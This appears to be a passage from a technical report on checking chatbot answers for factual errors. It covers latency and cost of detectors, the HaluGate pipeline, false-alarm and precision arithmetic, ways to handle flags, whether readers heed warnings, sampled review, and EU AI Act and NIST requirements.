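A chatbot's answer can change overnight because the company updated the model, the search returned different pages, or the model happened to pick different words. Asking the question several times on the same day would show how much of the variation is random. A single test can easily miss an intermittent error. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 20% of days, and the days are independent, a one-day test has an 80% chance of missing the error, while ten daily tests have an 11% chance.

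In an earlier analysis, from August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing fact checks of them. Several models gave misinformation both times, so publishing a correction online did not reliably fix their answers. OpenAI and Google objected that the developer access used in the test differs from their consumer products.

### Delay

How long a check takes depends mostly on whether it reads existing signals, runs a small classifier or searches for evidence. The table applies published measurements to an answer of 500 tokens, about 375 words. A model needs 12 seconds to write an answer of that length at the 24 milliseconds per token that Badu measured.

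| Check | Time added |
|---|---|
| Detector that reads the model's activations | 0.15 seconds |
| Three small classifiers run together on 512 tokens | 0.02 seconds |
| The same classifiers on 8,192 tokens | 0.1 seconds |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 5 to 15 seconds |
| Semantic entropy with five samples | 49 seconds |
| VeriScore and similar search-based checkers | Can exceed 100 seconds |

The measurements come from different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful. The classifier times are from *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which measured classifiers that sort requests by topic and look for attacks and personal data. A groundedness classifier of the same size should take about as long, but it would also have to read the supplied documents, so the time for 8,192 tokens matters. Without a graphics chip, one of these classifiers took 9.7 seconds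 to read that much text. On a graphics chip with 20 requests arriving at once, the three classifiers took a median of 1.1 seconds.

Large language models used as judges are slower than classifiers but faster than search-based checkers. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes them as typically 5 to 10 times slower than classifiers, in a discussion of filters for harmful content.

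Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so users are more likely to notice delays from checking. A probe can score each word before it appears, but a search-based checker can't start until a claim is complete. The operator therefore has to hold back each sentence until its check finishes or correct the text after the user may have read it. This makes search-based checks easier to fit into a research report that takes ten minutes to produce than into a conversation.

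The price per claim varies even more than the delay. For a chatbot that makes ten million claims a day, checking every claim against supplied documents would cost about $500 a day with Jev and $89,000 with GPT-6 Astra, at the prices reported by do Rosario and Atef. Both figures exclude the cost of finding the documents.

### HaluGate

One way to reduce the cost is to skip answers that don't need checking. HaluGate does this as part of vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program that sits between an application and several language models and chooses a model for each request. It works in three stages:

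1. A small classifier, the Sentinel, reads the user's question and decides whether the answer will need a factual check. It sends 40% to 60% of questions past the other two stages.
2. The Detector reads the question, the answer and any supporting material, such as documents from the user or the output of a database query. It marks the words that the material does not support.
3. The Explainer, an entailment classifier, compares each marked passage with the material. It labels the passage contradicted, unsupported (neither supported nor contradicted) or supported after all.

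If *p* is the share of questions that need checking and *k* is the average number of marked passages, the average cost per question is

*Cost* = *C*(Sentinel) + *p* × [*C*(Detector) + *k* × *C*(Explainer)]

The gate saves computation only if the Sentinel uses less computation than it avoids. When half of questions need a check, the later stages together must use more than twice as much computation as the Sentinel. The Sentinel takes a median of 55 milliseconds, and 110 at the 99th percentile, so it isn't worth running before a classifier that takes 100 milliseconds but is well worth running before a ten-second search. In HaluGate, the gate adds little delay because it runs alongside other classifiers before the model starts writing.

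Suppose HaluGate receives the sample answer about Pennsylvania and a 2021 page that names Tom Wolf and lists the members of both chambers. If every stage works, it labels the claim that the General Assembly has 203 members as contradicted and the Keystone Statehouse Census as unsupported. But it also labels "Harrisburg" as unsupported if the page doesn't mention the capital, so a true claim and an invented report get the same label. The outdated claim about Wolf passes because it matches the 2021 page.

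The third stage may be less reliable when the marked passage is short. According to the published formula, the Explainer compares only the marked words with the documents. If the Detector marks just "203", the number alone doesn't contradict the page, which lists 203 representatives.

The later stages don't check questions that the Sentinel skips. If it wrongly skips 10% of factual questions and the Detector finds 80% of the errors in the rest, the system finds only 72% overall. Liu, Chen and colleagues list code generation among the tasks that don't require factual verification, although code often contains invented package names. They have published HaluGate's design and timings but not its detection accuracy.

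### False alarms in a long answer

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of them wrong, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 15%. On average, it produces

True flags: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8

False flags: 19 × 0.15 = 2.85

Precision: 0.8 / (0.8 + 2.85) ≈ 22%

Nearly four in five flags are therefore wrong. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one correct claim is 1 − 0.85¹⁹, or about 95%. But mistakes probably cluster, because a detector that reacts to obscure names will flag several in one answer and none in another. Clustering would lower the 95% chance but not the average of 2.85 false flags.

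These rates are realistic, since they are slightly better than GauntletScore's. To reach a precision *P* with recall *R* on an answer with one wrong claim and 19 correct ones, a detector needs a false alarm rate of

*F* = *R* × (1 − *P*) / (19 × *P*)

For a precision of 50%, this gives 4.2%. The table keeps recall at 80%.

| False alarm rate | False flags per answer | Precision | Chance of flagging a correct claim |
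|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.85 | 22% | 95% |
| 10% | 1.90 | 30% | 86% |
| 4% | 0.76 | 51% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.19 | 81% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 89% | 9% |

A reader who has to investigate every flag would probably want a false alarm rate of about 1%. An operator can reach that rate with any detector by raising the threshold, but this also lowers recall. A detector that caught only 40% of errors at a 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 68%.

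Current chatbots may also make fewer errors than one in 20 claims, which would lower the detector's precision. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a 2026 test of answers about the news, found at least one factual error in about 30% of answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. If those answers had 20 claims each and the errors were independent, the 30% rate would mean about one wrong claim in 57, and the detector's precision would be 9%. At ChatGPT's rate, precision would be between 2% and 3%. Forum AI used AI judges calibrated against experts, so its figures probably include some false alarms.

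### What to do with a flag

HaluGate can be set to block a flagged answer, put a warning at the top, pass the flag to the application in a hidden header, or record the flag without changing the answer. Other systems decline to answer, rewrite the flagged text or search for evidence. The false alarm rate largely determines which of these responses is sensible.

Blocking is the most sensitive to false alarms because a single flag rejects the whole answer. If a checker wrongly flags 15% of correct claims, blocking would reject 96% of answers with 20 correct claims. At 1%, it would still reject 18%. Blocking therefore suits short answers and exact lookups better than long explanations.

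Abstaining has a similar drawback: Obeso and colleagues' probe removed more than half of the correct answers along with most of the wrong ones. In a long answer, a system can delete just the flagged claims. In the example with 20 claims, this leaves an average of 0.2 wrong claims and 16.15 correct ones, which lowers the share of wrong claims from 5% to 1.2%. It also removes 15% of the correct claims, and some of the remaining sentences may no longer make sense.

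Rewriting keeps more of the answer but can introduce new errors, such as replacing a current fact with one from an outdated document. A rewrite therefore needs its own check, preferably by a different detector from the one that flagged the original answer.

Checking flagged claims with a search makes better use of an imprecise detector, because a false alarm leads only to an extra search. Suppose the search-based checker also has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 15%, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's. It has to check an average of 3.65 claims per answer instead of 20. On average, it confirms 0.64 true flags and 0.43 false ones per answer, which raises precision from 22% to 60%. Overall recall falls to 64%, because both checkers must catch the error. The gain would be smaller if both made mistakes on the same obscure claims.

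The main uncertainty is how well the search works. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models checking claims from memory had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but the gain varied by model. Evidence selected in advance by people could also help, which favors products with a fixed library.

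### Whether readers act on warnings

Marking doubtful text removes no content and lets readers decide whether to trust it, but it works only if they notice the marks and respond sensibly. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, an article on research by the Open Data Institute, notes that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system more than themselves. Links to sources may not help much, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them, as Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

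Experiments on warnings are more encouraging, at least when the warnings are accurate. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) had people compare cars using a search tool built on a language model. People often accepted the tool's mistakes, but they were considerably better at spotting errors when the information was color-coded by the model's confidence. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

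The effect of highlighting also depends on how the highlighted parts are chosen. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers code suggestions with some parts highlighted. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights showed what a separate model predicted they would edit. Highlighting the parts to which the code model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting.

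None of these experiments shows how people respond after months of mostly false warnings, but hospitals offer some evidence. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often right, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one. A detector with a precision of 22%, meaning that 78% of its warnings are false, would give readers similar reasons to ignore them.

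Another risk is that readers might assume unmarked claims have passed a check. A checker with 80% recall leaves one error in five unmarked. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings.

Warnings also need to improve on how well people do without them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. The study did not test warnings, but it suggests that occasional errors don't cancel out what people learn on average, though a wrong deadline can still cause someone to miss their chance to vote.

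### Review after release

An operator can also use sampled review, checking a random selection of answers each week with a slow, careful method instead of checking every answer in real time. If 5% of claims are wrong, a sample of about 1,800 claims is enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point (at 95% confidence). At DeepFact-Eval's price of $1.16 per claim, that costs about $2,100. A sample of 200 claims gives a margin of three points.

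The sample has to include answers that the runtime detector did not flag. Reviewing only flagged answers measures the detector's precision but does not show the errors it missed. Sampling also comes too late to help a user who has already received an error, unless the operator contacts them.

Asking a model the same questions each day reveals change better than monitoring users' questions does, because a shift in the answers can't come from a shift in what users ask. Full Fact's benchmark works this way from outside the companies. The answer key needs updating as facts change, and a small set of questions may miss problems it doesn't cover.

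NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests 11 chatbots every quarter on ten false claims spreading online. In January 2026, the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Using claims from current news keeps the test relevant to what people are asking. It also makes results from different quarters hard to compare, because a lower rate could mean either better chatbots or easier claims.

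### Three settings

The best split between tests before release and checks at run time depends on how much the developer knows in advance. The developer of a general chatbot knows little about what users will ask or which pages a search will return, but can still use tests to compare models, measure how often they guess, and set thresholds for runtime detectors. Checking every claim by search would be too slow for most conversations. Instead, the system can search before answering questions whose answers change, such as who holds an office, and use a probe to decide which other claims to search for. It should mark claims for the reader rarely, and only based on evidence the reader can open. Sampled review has to cover the rest, including questions the system answered without searching.

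A medical assistant with a fixed library is more predictable. Before release, its developer can review every document, write questions with known answers, and measure the detector's false alarm rate on the documents it will use. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives one reason not to rely on a general chatbot's memory, although the five chatbots studied date from February 2025 and the topics were already prone to misinformation. At run time, a groundedness check can compare each recommendation with the library, and a delay of a few seconds is probably acceptable. When a recommendation fails the check, showing the relevant passage is safer than rewriting the answer automatically.

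The library is the weak point, because a groundedness check will pass advice from a withdrawn guideline that is still in it. The operator has to record when each guideline stops applying and remove or label it that day, since even a careful test at launch can't catch a guideline that changes six months later.

For a coding tool, many checks at run time are exact and take little compute. A program can look up every package name before installing anything, compare function calls with the package versions on the user's computer, and run the project's own tests. Those installed versions can be checked only at run time. The program can reasonably block the installation of an unregistered package, because false alarms are rare once it handles import names and built-in modules correctly. Tests before release help in choosing a model that invents fewer package names, but even the best models in Churilov's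 study invented some. A programmer still has to review the code, because neither kind of check can establish whether it does what the user wanted.

### What the EU and NIST ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of check for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how the provider measured it. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means that providers must collect and analyze performance data after the system goes on sale. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

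The EU has postponed these rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2028 date could apply to a medical assistant if it counts as a device that needs outside approval. General chatbots and coding tools are usually not high-risk. Separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. These duties cover documentation and, for the most capable models, evaluation and incident reporting, but they set no accuracy level for factual claims.

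Accuracy in Article 15 means how well a system performs its task. The article does not require a provider to check each claim in an answer, and it sets no minimum recall or maximum false alarm rate. A provider could comply by running good tests and monitoring a sample of outputs, if those are appropriate to the system's purpose.

In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Generative AI Profile*. The profile lists 12 risks, including "confabulation", its word for confidently stated false content. It suggests that organizations verify the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during ongoing monitoring, and it warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests.
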